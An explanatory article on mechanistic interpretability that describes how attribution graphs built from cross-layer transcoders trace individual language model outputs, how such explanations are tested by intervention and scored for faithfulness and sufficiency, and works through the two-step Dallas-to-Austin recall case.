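# Worked Explanations of Individual Language Model Outputs

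## How an output is traced back through a language model

A worked explanation of a language model's output describes the internal steps by which the model produced one particular piece of text. It is supported by experiments in which researchers alter those steps and check whether the text changes as the explanation implies. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe in human terms what the parts of a trained neural network compute. Researchers have published few such explanations, and the best known come from two companion papers by the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a commercial model. The cases in the second paper include the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a couplet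 whose rhyme word the model represented internally before it began the line, and invented answers about people with familiar names. *Circuit Tracing* also traces the sum 36 + 59.

All of these cases rely on the same kind of diagram, the attribution graph. Reading one requires some knowledge of how a language model turns input into output.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and outputs one new token at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph of output therefore comes from perhaps a hundred separate computations, so tracing an output strictly means tracing a single token.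 Ameisen and colleagues use the running example "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a prompt that a small 18-layer research model continues with "DAG". Because "DAG" is a single token, one trace covers the rest of the acronym.

At each token position, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a fixed code for the token (its embedding). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and the tracing method relies heavily on this. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each vocabulary item to produce the logits.

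Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention pattern sets how heavily to draw on each earlier one, and separate weights determine what gets copied. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and consist of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

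Listing the active neurons and what each one stands for is a poor way to explain an output, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds to several things with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. This is possible because a space of a few thousand dimensions contains far more than a few thousand directions that barely overlap. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) adds that neurons are often at some value other than zero, which makes it hard to tell when one counts as active.

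### From neurons to features

The remedy is to train a second network that redescribes the first in more readable units, called features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such as the word "digital", or promotes a recognisable kind of output, such as a word that starts with D.

Ameisen and colleagues get their features from a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's MLP layers. It has two parts. The encoder computes how active each feature is, given the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$:

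$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ belongs to one feature, and multiplying it by $x^{\ell}$ gives that feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU is a gate: it passes the pre-activation through unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and outputs zero otherwise. The decoder then tries to rebuild the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ from the feature activations:

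$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum over $\ell'$ makes the transcoder cross-layer. A feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the rebuilt MLP output at that layer and at every later one.

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features that pushes most activations to exactly zero. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained, about 235 of the 30 million features were active on an average token. Someone studying what the model computed at that token therefore has a couple of hundred candidate features to examine, which is a lot but still few enough to read through.

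A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's nonlinear computation. The path from one feature to a later one then no longer passes through many interacting neurons. Sparse autoencoders, an older and more common tool, also split activity into features, but they reconstruct the same activity they receive. They therefore show what the model represents at one location, but not the computation between locations.

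Transcoders can also work strictly one layer at a time. This version takes less compute to train per feature, but its diagrams can be repetitive. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The collapsed diagram is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that its causal structure differs from the original model's if that model really does amplify the signal step by step.

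### The replacement model, and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for the transcoder's features and its attention layers unchanged. It only approximates the original, and small errors in early layers compound in later ones. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts.

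For a single prompt, researchers can remove the mismatch between the transcoder's reconstruction and the true MLP output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe how in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the two at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. In the diagram, this difference appears as an error node, which represents activity that the features fail to reproduce and that nobody can interpret. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

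Then they also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. Before each layer, a model rescales its vector by dividing it by a measure of the vector's size. That size depends on everything in the vector, so the division would make the effect of each contribution depend on all the others. With the denominators fixed, normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant. With the attention patterns fixed, attention still carries information from one position to another, but linearly. The resulting explanation leaves out why the attention patterns took the shape they did, which matters a great deal for some prompts.

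The result is the local replacement model, which reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on its own prompt because the error terms guarantee it by construction. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Exact agreement on the unaltered prompt does not show whether the two models use the same mechanism. Researchers test this by perturbing both models and comparing their responses. The degree to which the models respond alike is called mechanistic faithfulness.

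### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model computes one output token from one prompt. It has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of the most likely output tokens. A feature active at two positions counts as two nodes.

Each edge carries a number, the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. For a source that is a feature, it is the source's activation times a linear weight:

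$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The second formula is easier to follow from left to right. The source feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream. The matrix $J$, a Jacobian computed with the frozen quantities held constant, describes how that addition travels to the target's layer and position, directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The target's encoder vector then measures how much of what arrives is something the target responds to. The formula includes a sum because a cross-layer feature writes at several layers, and one edge combines the effects of all those writes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes, in restating the formula, that each write may influence the target.

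With everything nonlinear frozen or replaced, the target's input is a plain sum of what earlier nodes added. The encoder multiplies that sum by fixed weights, and multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up. So a feature's pre-activation $h_t$ is the total of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

(Transcoders with bias terms add a constant.) The only nonlinear step left in the whole graph is the threshold at each feature.

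A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A target feature with a threshold of 1.0 receives input from three source features. The last column shows the case where the sign of source A's activation is reversed.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Edge after reversing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
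| Pre-activation | | | 1.3 | −1.1 |

The target is active because its total, 1.3, is above its threshold. Reversing A lowers the total to −1.1 and switches the target off. Setting A to zero would also switch it off, since that leaves 0.1. So would removing C alone, because the remaining 0.9 is just below the threshold, even though C's edge is only a third the size of A's. An edge measures a contribution to the total, but whether the target would be active without that contribution depends on how close the total is to the threshold. A reader who looks only for the thickest arrows can miss this.

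A researcher computes the edges backwards, starting from an output logit. One backward pass through the frozen model gives the edges into that logit from every earlier node. The researcher then repeats this for the features that matter most. Hanna and Ameisen cap the number of feature nodes at 7,500, and report times from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

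### Pruning, labels and supernodes

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Pruning cuts it down to the part that carries most of the influence on the output. The procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they become shares. In the invented example the shares are about 63% for A, 16% for B and 21% for C. Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of that path. If $A$ now stands for the whole table of shares, the matrix

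$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

contains the combined strength of all paths, of every length, between each pair of nodes. The procedure ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits, keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of it, and then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

Ameisen and colleagues found that this typically left a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. They call the thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Because the shares come from absolute values, a suppressing edge like B's counts as influence just as a promoting one does.

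The remaining web of features is labelled only with numbers, so a person has to work out what each feature means. The researcher looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and features in late layers tend to promote particular words ("say DAG"), so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They acknowledge making many labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, where they could later check a feature against every possible pair of inputs, which nobody can do for vaguer subjects.

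The researcher then groups related features into supernodes and treats each group as one step of the explanation. On the acronym prompt, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the initial D mattered for this output, and all three features fed the same later features, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. Features are often narrower than the concept a person has in mind. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve.

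Grouping has remained manual. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering methods and found none that covered the range of groupings they needed, and in November 2025 Hanna and colleagues still described creating supernodes as highly manual. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. The boxes in a published diagram depend partly on judgement, and the diagram shows only part of the pruned graph. The diagram for the acronym shows one path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for its initial in the right place, and from there to "say DAG".

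### Interventions

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing the activity of chosen features inside the original model and observing how later features and the output change. Running the same test on the replacement model would show only whether they had read the graph correctly.

With a per-layer transcoder the operation is simple. If $z$ is the list of feature activations and $z'$ the altered list, the researcher adds $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's output and runs the rest of the model. The researcher can inhibit a feature by setting its activation to zero or to a negative multiple of its usual value, or amplify it by multiplying its activation by a number greater than one. To swap features, the researcher traces a second, similar prompt, notes which features fill the corresponding role there, then inhibits the original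 group and activates the other. Lindsey and colleagues exchange one US state for another in this way.

Hanna and colleagues give a simple case of inhibition. The open model Gemma-2 (2B) normally continues the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish. When they held the features for Spanish at −2 times their original value, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball.

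Researchers choose the strength of an intervention by trial and error. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation before the output changed, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym case, reversing the "say _A" supernode had only a minor effect on the output, partly because it held one feature while "say D_" held six. Setting it to −5 times its original activation produced a clear effect. A strong intervention that works is weaker evidence than a mild one that works, because it moves the model further from any state it would reach in ordinary use.

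A cross-layer feature in layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3. Altering the feature by adding the change at both layers during an ordinary run may count it twice, because the change at layer 2 can already alter what layer 3 computes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature altered, and hold the outputs at those values. The MLPs after the last layer of the range, called the intervention layer, respond freely. Attention patterns keep their original values throughout.

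When the outputs are held fixed, some of the predicted effects are bound to occur. Suppose a researcher inhibits the "Analytics" features, and the graph shows them promoting "say _A", which promotes "say DA_", which promotes the token "DAG". If the range extends to the layer where the "say _A" features take their input, those features must fall because of the same fixed weights that produced the edge, just as reversing A in the invented example had to bring the total to −1.1. A drop in that bar of a chart is therefore not evidence about the original model. The informative results are whether "say DA_" also falls and whether "DAG" becomes less likely.

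Those later effects can fail to appear, according to Lindsey and colleagues, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm them or because the chain of steps does not exist in the original model. They therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They also fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any results, so they could not change them to fit the results. The choice of layers still leaves some freedom. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues picked the range of layers for each supernode that gave the largest effect on the output, so the reported effects are best cases.

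### The models and the tools

The main published cases concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It was Anthropic's lightweight production model when the two papers appeared. Lindsey and colleagues traced it using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun those traces.

People can try the same prompts on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, announced on 29 May 2025, let anyone build attribution graphs for models with openly available weights, at first Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and test the graphs by altering features. The website Neuronpedia hosts a version that needs no programming. Ready-made transcoders help because training one takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on a single H100 processor for a 2-billion-parameter model and more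 than 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. By November 2025, the library of Hanna and colleagues covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, though it had only per-layer transcoders for the larger ones.

Researchers have since begun to explain the attention patterns that earlier graphs held fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of these patterns to the graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced public graphs with interpretable attention nodes, built on a method from the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs are for Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the ones most people use.

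## What it would mean to explain an output fully

Whether an attribution graph and a few successful interventions explain an output depends on what the reader wants from an explanation. A reader can reasonably want an explanation to be at least four things: intelligible, sufficient, faithful and contrastive. One can have some of these qualities and lack others.

One of the simpler traces shows what each demand requires. The 18-layer research model continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", giving it a probability of 65%. Ameisen and colleagues traced that token back along two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and runs through features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

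### Four demands

An account is intelligible if a person can understand its parts. Parts labeled "Michael Jordan" and "say a sport" meet this standard, but a list of numbered features with no labels does not. An account is sufficient if the named parts would still produce the output with the rest of the model removed.

A faithful account must correctly predict how the model responds to interventions. If the sport and Jordan paths run in parallel, suppressing either set of features should make "basketball" less likely while leaving the other set mostly unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tried both interventions and found roughly this pattern.

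An account is contrastive if it tells the reader why the model wrote "basketball" and not some given alternative, such as "football".

An account can meet some of these demands and fail others. A full record of the model's arithmetic on the prompt would be sufficient and faithful, but nobody could read it. "The model has learned that Jordan played basketball" is readable and contrastive, but it yields no prediction about any particular feature. The local replacement model is sufficient but only partly intelligible, because it needs error terms to match the model exactly. The Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes this dependence as a key limitation. A sufficient account may also be unfaithful. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might compute in a fundamentally different way from the model, and so go wrong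 on unfamiliar inputs.

The contrastive demand has a simple arithmetical form. The edges into a logit add up, so the contribution of a feature $s$ to the gap between two candidate tokens is the difference between its two edges:

$$A_{s \to \text{basketball}} - A_{s \to \text{football}}$$

With invented numbers for the Jordan prompt:

| Source | Edge to "basketball" | Edge to "football" | Contribution to the gap |
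|---|---|---|---|
| Sport features | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Basketball features | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The sport features supply two thirds of the score of "basketball" but only about 9% of its lead over "football". They would matter a great deal in explaining why the model wrote "basketball" rather than "the". An output therefore has no single list of important features, because the list depends on which alternative the reader compares it with. The software of Hanna and colleagues lets a researcher trace back from the difference between two logits. By default, though, it traces up to ten of the most likely next tokens, and a feature that promotes all of them equally can rank high in the graph without affecting which of them is more likely.

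### How much of the output the features account for

The most direct test of sufficiency is to run the replacement model with no errors added back. For the 18-layer model, the features and the model's own attention layers were enough to recover its top token only about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues sampled the prompts at random, then kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude tokens too easy to be interesting. The test is harsh because one error anywhere in the computation can spoil the final answer, and excluding the easy tokens probably makes it harsher.

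A less strict measure is the normalised reconstruction error, roughly the share of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. It was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest one of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best-known cases all come from Haiku, where the error is nearly twice as large. The graph scores below are for the smaller, 18-layer model, so they may overstate how well the method works on Haiku.

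Two scores measure how much of a particular graph the error nodes account for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates both and classes them as sufficiency metrics. The completeness score takes each node in the graph, finds the share of its input that comes from features or prompt tokens and not from error nodes, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from errors, then

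$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The replacement score is stricter. It is the fraction of the influence on the output that a reader could trace back to the prompt only through features, not error nodes.

Suppose every node in a graph gets a fifth of its input from errors. Completeness is then 0.8, regardless of the graph's shape. A path with two edges, from a token to a feature to the output, keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its strength, while a path with three edges keeps 0.51 and one with four keeps 0.41. Longer chains of reasoning therefore get lower replacement scores, even when the share of error at each step is the same.

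Ameisen and colleagues score a graph from the 18-layer model for the token "telephone" after the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via". With the cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so nearly two fifths of the influence on the output started at nodes that nobody can interpret. With per-layer transcoders, completeness on the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Longer paths are a likely reason. On a different prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

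The graphs with those scores are still far too big to take in, and pruning them to make them easier to read lowers their completeness further. When the acronym graph, also from the 18-layer model, was pruned from 236 nodes to 55 and then 27, its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58, with the pruned nodes counted as errors.

Readers remember the diagram of five or ten labelled boxes that the researchers drew from the 55-node graph, rather than the graph itself. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure the sufficiency of these diagrams. They say this was intentional, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem when the prompt is a sum. Leaving those parts out is sensible, but it means that readers have no figure for how much of the output a diagram accounts for, and the 0.80 and 0.61 above do not measure this.

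Someone could measure how fully an explanation accounts for an output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* adapts the completeness and replacement scores to simplified graphs by giving credit only to features that belong to a labelled group. Completeness becomes the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features, and replacement becomes the share of influence from prompt to output that flows through them. Ameisen and colleagues instead suggest comparing similar prompts and setting aside the features that all of them share, which would at least separate the uninteresting parts of the computation from the parts the explanation misses.

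### How the model responds to interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested faithfulness in bulk, beyond the hand-picked interventions in their case studies. On 20 prompts they switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activity of later features changed. They then compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse. (They give this figure without naming the model.)

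A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify features that matter, but weaker evidence about how those features matter. The influence score ignores signs, so the comparison cannot show whether a feature that should suppress another actually promotes it. Some of the agreement also results from the experiment's design, because the experimenters held MLP outputs fixed in the layers just after each altered feature.

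For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting shifts in internal state layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated) and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. For the 18-layer model's largest transcoder, the similarity one layer after the change ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over the following layers, with errors in the size of the shifts growing much faster than errors in their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the local replacement model's normalisation denominators are fixed, so it cannot damp a disturbance by rescaling its activity at every layer as the original model can.

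Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error and better completeness and replacement scores, but their responses were slightly less faithful in direction and considerably less faithful in size. Similarly, cross-layer transcoders clearly beat per-layer ones on replacement, but the two had about the same cosine similarity, and per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the change. Training transcoders only to raise the sufficiency scores could therefore make explanations less faithful.

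These results seem to conflict with the case studies, where most interventions worked. The case studies probably succeeded because their tests are less demanding. The researchers typically change a whole supernode at once, at the layers where the effect is largest, and check whether other supernodes and the output go up or down. The graph implies an exact number for every pair of features, and nobody tests most of those numbers. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse, and conclude that the circuits may be accurate at that level, with much room for improvement in the finer detail.

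A faithful explanation in this sense can also include mechanisms that were not necessary for the output. If two mechanisms push towards the same answer, removing either one may leave the output unchanged, even though both contributed to it. An intervention that does not change the output therefore does not establish whether the mechanism it targeted was involved.

### One output and a whole task

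Research on circuits used to have a different goal. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the usual practice as finding a circuit, the smallest part of the model whose behaviour on a given task matches that of the whole model. A circuit typically consists of entire attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and MLP layers, and the evidence for it comes from many prompts taken together.

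*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. It traces the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses for indirect-object identification. Given "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the model should continue with "Kelly". The paper judges the circuit by three criteria. In the definitions that follow, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(X)$ is performance on the task when only the components in $X$ are working.

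- Faithfulness requires that the circuit alone perform like the model: $F(C) \approx F(M)$.
- Completeness requires that this remain true after damage. For any group of components $K$ within the circuit, $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$. A circuit that leaves out a backup component fails here, because the whole model can recover from a loss that the circuit cannot.
- Minimality requires that every component earn its place. For each one there must be some $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone, removing that component as well makes a clear difference.

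Readers of both literatures can easily confuse the terms. In this older sense, faithfulness is close to what this section calls sufficiency, and completeness has little to do with the completeness score of an attribution graph. Faithfulness is also easier to check because it is a single measurement, whereas completeness and minimality involve a search through possible circuits, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* points out.

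All three criteria concern average performance over a task, whereas an attribution graph describes how a model produced a single output. In a joint review from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces", as distinct from general algorithms. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

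In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trace is just one instance of the task's circuit, using the indirect-object task. They wrote 15 wordings, each in two versions that differ in which of the two people is named first, and filled in each of the 30 resulting templates 100 times to make 3,000 prompts. They ran these on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

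Their method uses no transcoder and, unlike the graphs described so far, explains attention. It starts from the components that directly raise the right answer's score. For each attention head involved, it looks for a small set of signals (each is what one earlier component wrote in one direction) whose removal would make the head stop attending to the relevant token. It repeats this for the heads that wrote those signals, and so on back towards the input. The researchers measured how much each pair of prompts' circuits overlapped and grouped similar circuits.

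No single circuit for the task was found in any of the three models. The circuits fell into families, and the basis for the grouping varied by model. In GPT-2 small, circuits were grouped by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they were grouped mostly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they split only weakly by order, and several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings.

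The families also differ in how GPT-2 small finds the answer. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, the right answer is the second name in the pair. Four attention heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled "second item in parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match leads a later head to attend to "Kelly" and copy it to the output. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so that marker doesn't help, and the model relies on more general signals about parallel structure. The same head copies the name in both cases, but the signals it receives are so different that their cosine similarity is negative. An account that lists only heads would give the two outputs the same explanation.

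How many circuits a task has depends on how finely one compares them. The families Franco and colleagues found were most distinct when the comparison included the direction of each signal, and less distinct when it covered only which components took part or which were connected. The two GPT-2 families also shared some parts, including one head whose incoming signals were nearly identical in both. Prompts can still share a mechanism when a task has no single circuit, and the researchers propose the most typical circuit of each family as a practical unit of study.

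The labels are less reliable than the routes. An automatic procedure labelled the signals that drove each model's attention, and a signal counted as interpretable if a language model acting as judge matched its label to the signal's strongest examples more often than to random text. By this modest standard, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

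Researchers can correctly explain one output without explaining the task in general, and vice versa. A trace of the model's computation on one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded. A circuit averaged over many prompts may blend two mechanisms and fail to describe how the model produced a particular output.

### An explanation as a sufficient condition

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes robustness to rewording part of the definition. It looks for a small set of neurons that, when held at chosen values, keep the model's output the same even when the prompt changes. It gets the neurons' activity and contributions from circuit-tracing software, so its "neurons" appear to be what this section calls features.

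A rule $r$ in their scheme is a list of neurons with a fixed value for each. Its precision on a prompt $x$ is the probability that the model $f$, with the rule enforced, gives the original output on an edited version $x'$ of the prompt:

$$\text{Prec}(r, x) = P_{x'}\left[f(x' \mid do(r)) = f(x)\right]$$

The edits delete or replace words, or add a neutral opening such as "Note that". A rule is a sufficient condition if its precision reaches a threshold, set at 0.9, and the explanation is the smallest such rule. The search for this rule adds neurons in order of their contribution, keeps those that raise precision, and finally drops any that prove unnecessary. It does not guarantee the smallest possible set.

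They tested this on Gemma-2-2B with two datasets and compared it with fixing the top 3, 5 or 10 contributors in an attribution graph. On sentiment classification, their rules used 1.5 neurons on average and had a precision of 92%, compared with 31% to 46% for the top contributors. On completing factual statements, the rules used 2.8 neurons on average and had a precision of 93%, compared with 48% to 50%. The rules were also more stable when a neutral opening was added to the prompt, though on the sentiment task their advantage over the top 10 contributors was well within the margin of error.

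Fixing the nodes with the largest contributions in a graph is often not enough to keep the output the same. It is less clear that the neurons in Yu and colleagues' rules explain the output. Yu and colleagues set each neuron to 6.5 times its highest recorded activity across the edited prompts. At that setting, a neuron that promotes the word "positive" may well force that word, whether or not it produced the word originally. They note that too high a multiple would reduce the method to finding the output that a single neuron most promotes. Their rules do give control over the output. Fixing a few neurons made the model complete English prompts in Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 60% for examples in the prompt. But this shows that the neurons can produce an output, not that they did so before anyone changed their activity.

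Their sufficiency also differs from the property that the replacement model tests. The rest of Gemma keeps running while the rule is applied and may do most of the computation, whereas the replacement model uses none of the original MLPs.

### The sense in which the published cases succeed

Nobody has yet published an explanation of a language model's output that is full in the strictest sense, with every part intelligible, nothing missing, every predicted response confirmed and every alternative accounted for. The four best-known cases (the capital, the rhyme, the sum and the invented answer) all fall short. Their graphs contain error nodes and leave the attention patterns unexplained, and their diagrams show only a hand-picked part of the rest. Ameisen and colleagues call the circuits they describe "only a partial description of the model's computation". When Anthropic released the tools,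 it likewise wrote that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

The four cases do offer partial causal explanations. In each, researchers identified at least one internal step that a person can recognise and that was active on the prompt. When they altered that step in the original model, the output changed broadly as their account implied. This is good evidence that the step helped cause the output. It also answers one contrastive question, such as why the model named one capital rather than another, though it may not explain why the model answered with a city at all. Explanations in other fields are often partial in the same way. For example, an investigator can explain a crash by tracing it to a worn brake, without describing the rest of the car.

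The strength of a partial explanation depends largely on how specific its confirmed prediction was. If suppressing a step only makes the original answer less likely, that result fits many explanations, including that the researchers simply damaged the model. The result is much harder to explain in other ways if they replace a step and the model gives the particular new answer that the replacement implies.

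## Intermediate steps in two-step factual recall

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would probably first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Researchers call this a two-hop question. The first hop is from Dallas to Texas, the bridge entity, and the second is from Texas to Austin. The model has to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so if it uses Texas as an intermediate step, it does so within a single pass through its layers.

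### What counts as an intermediate step

An intermediate step is an internal state that represents an unstated fact and that the model's answer depends on. For the Dallas prompt, some part of the model's activity would have to represent Texas, and the answer "Austin" would have to depend on that part.

The model could also reach "Austin" through a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. Its training data must include many passages that mention both cities, and it could learn from these to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

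The model may also represent Texas without using it. Researchers often look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. A probe might detect Texas only because the model recalls many facts about Dallas whenever the name appears, even if it computes the answer another way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) documents a failure of this kind. When the second hop of a question differed from the training data, the model's lower layers still built the correct intermediate representation. But the upper layers had mostly learned to turn such representations into outputs, not to reason further with them, and the model got the answer wrong.

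| What the model does | Can a probe read "Texas"? | Does replacing Texas with California yield "Sacramento"? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an intermediate step | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a shortcut | Not necessarily | No |
| Represents Texas but ignores it | Yes | No |

Probing therefore cannot establish that a model uses an intermediate step, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test for one. The table is also too simple, because a model can use an intermediate step and a shortcut at the same time.

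### The Dallas trace

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The branches meet in a group labelled "say Austin", which promotes the final token. Neither branch alone determines the answer, since Houston is also in Texas and Sacramento is also a capital.

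The researchers then inhibited each group in the original model.

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features and the "say Austin" features after them, but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin", and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

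This is good evidence that the branches are separate. If the interventions had simply damaged the model, they would probably have disrupted both branches.

For the most important test, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. Its graph had the same shape, with California replacing Texas and "say Sacramento" replacing "say Austin". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

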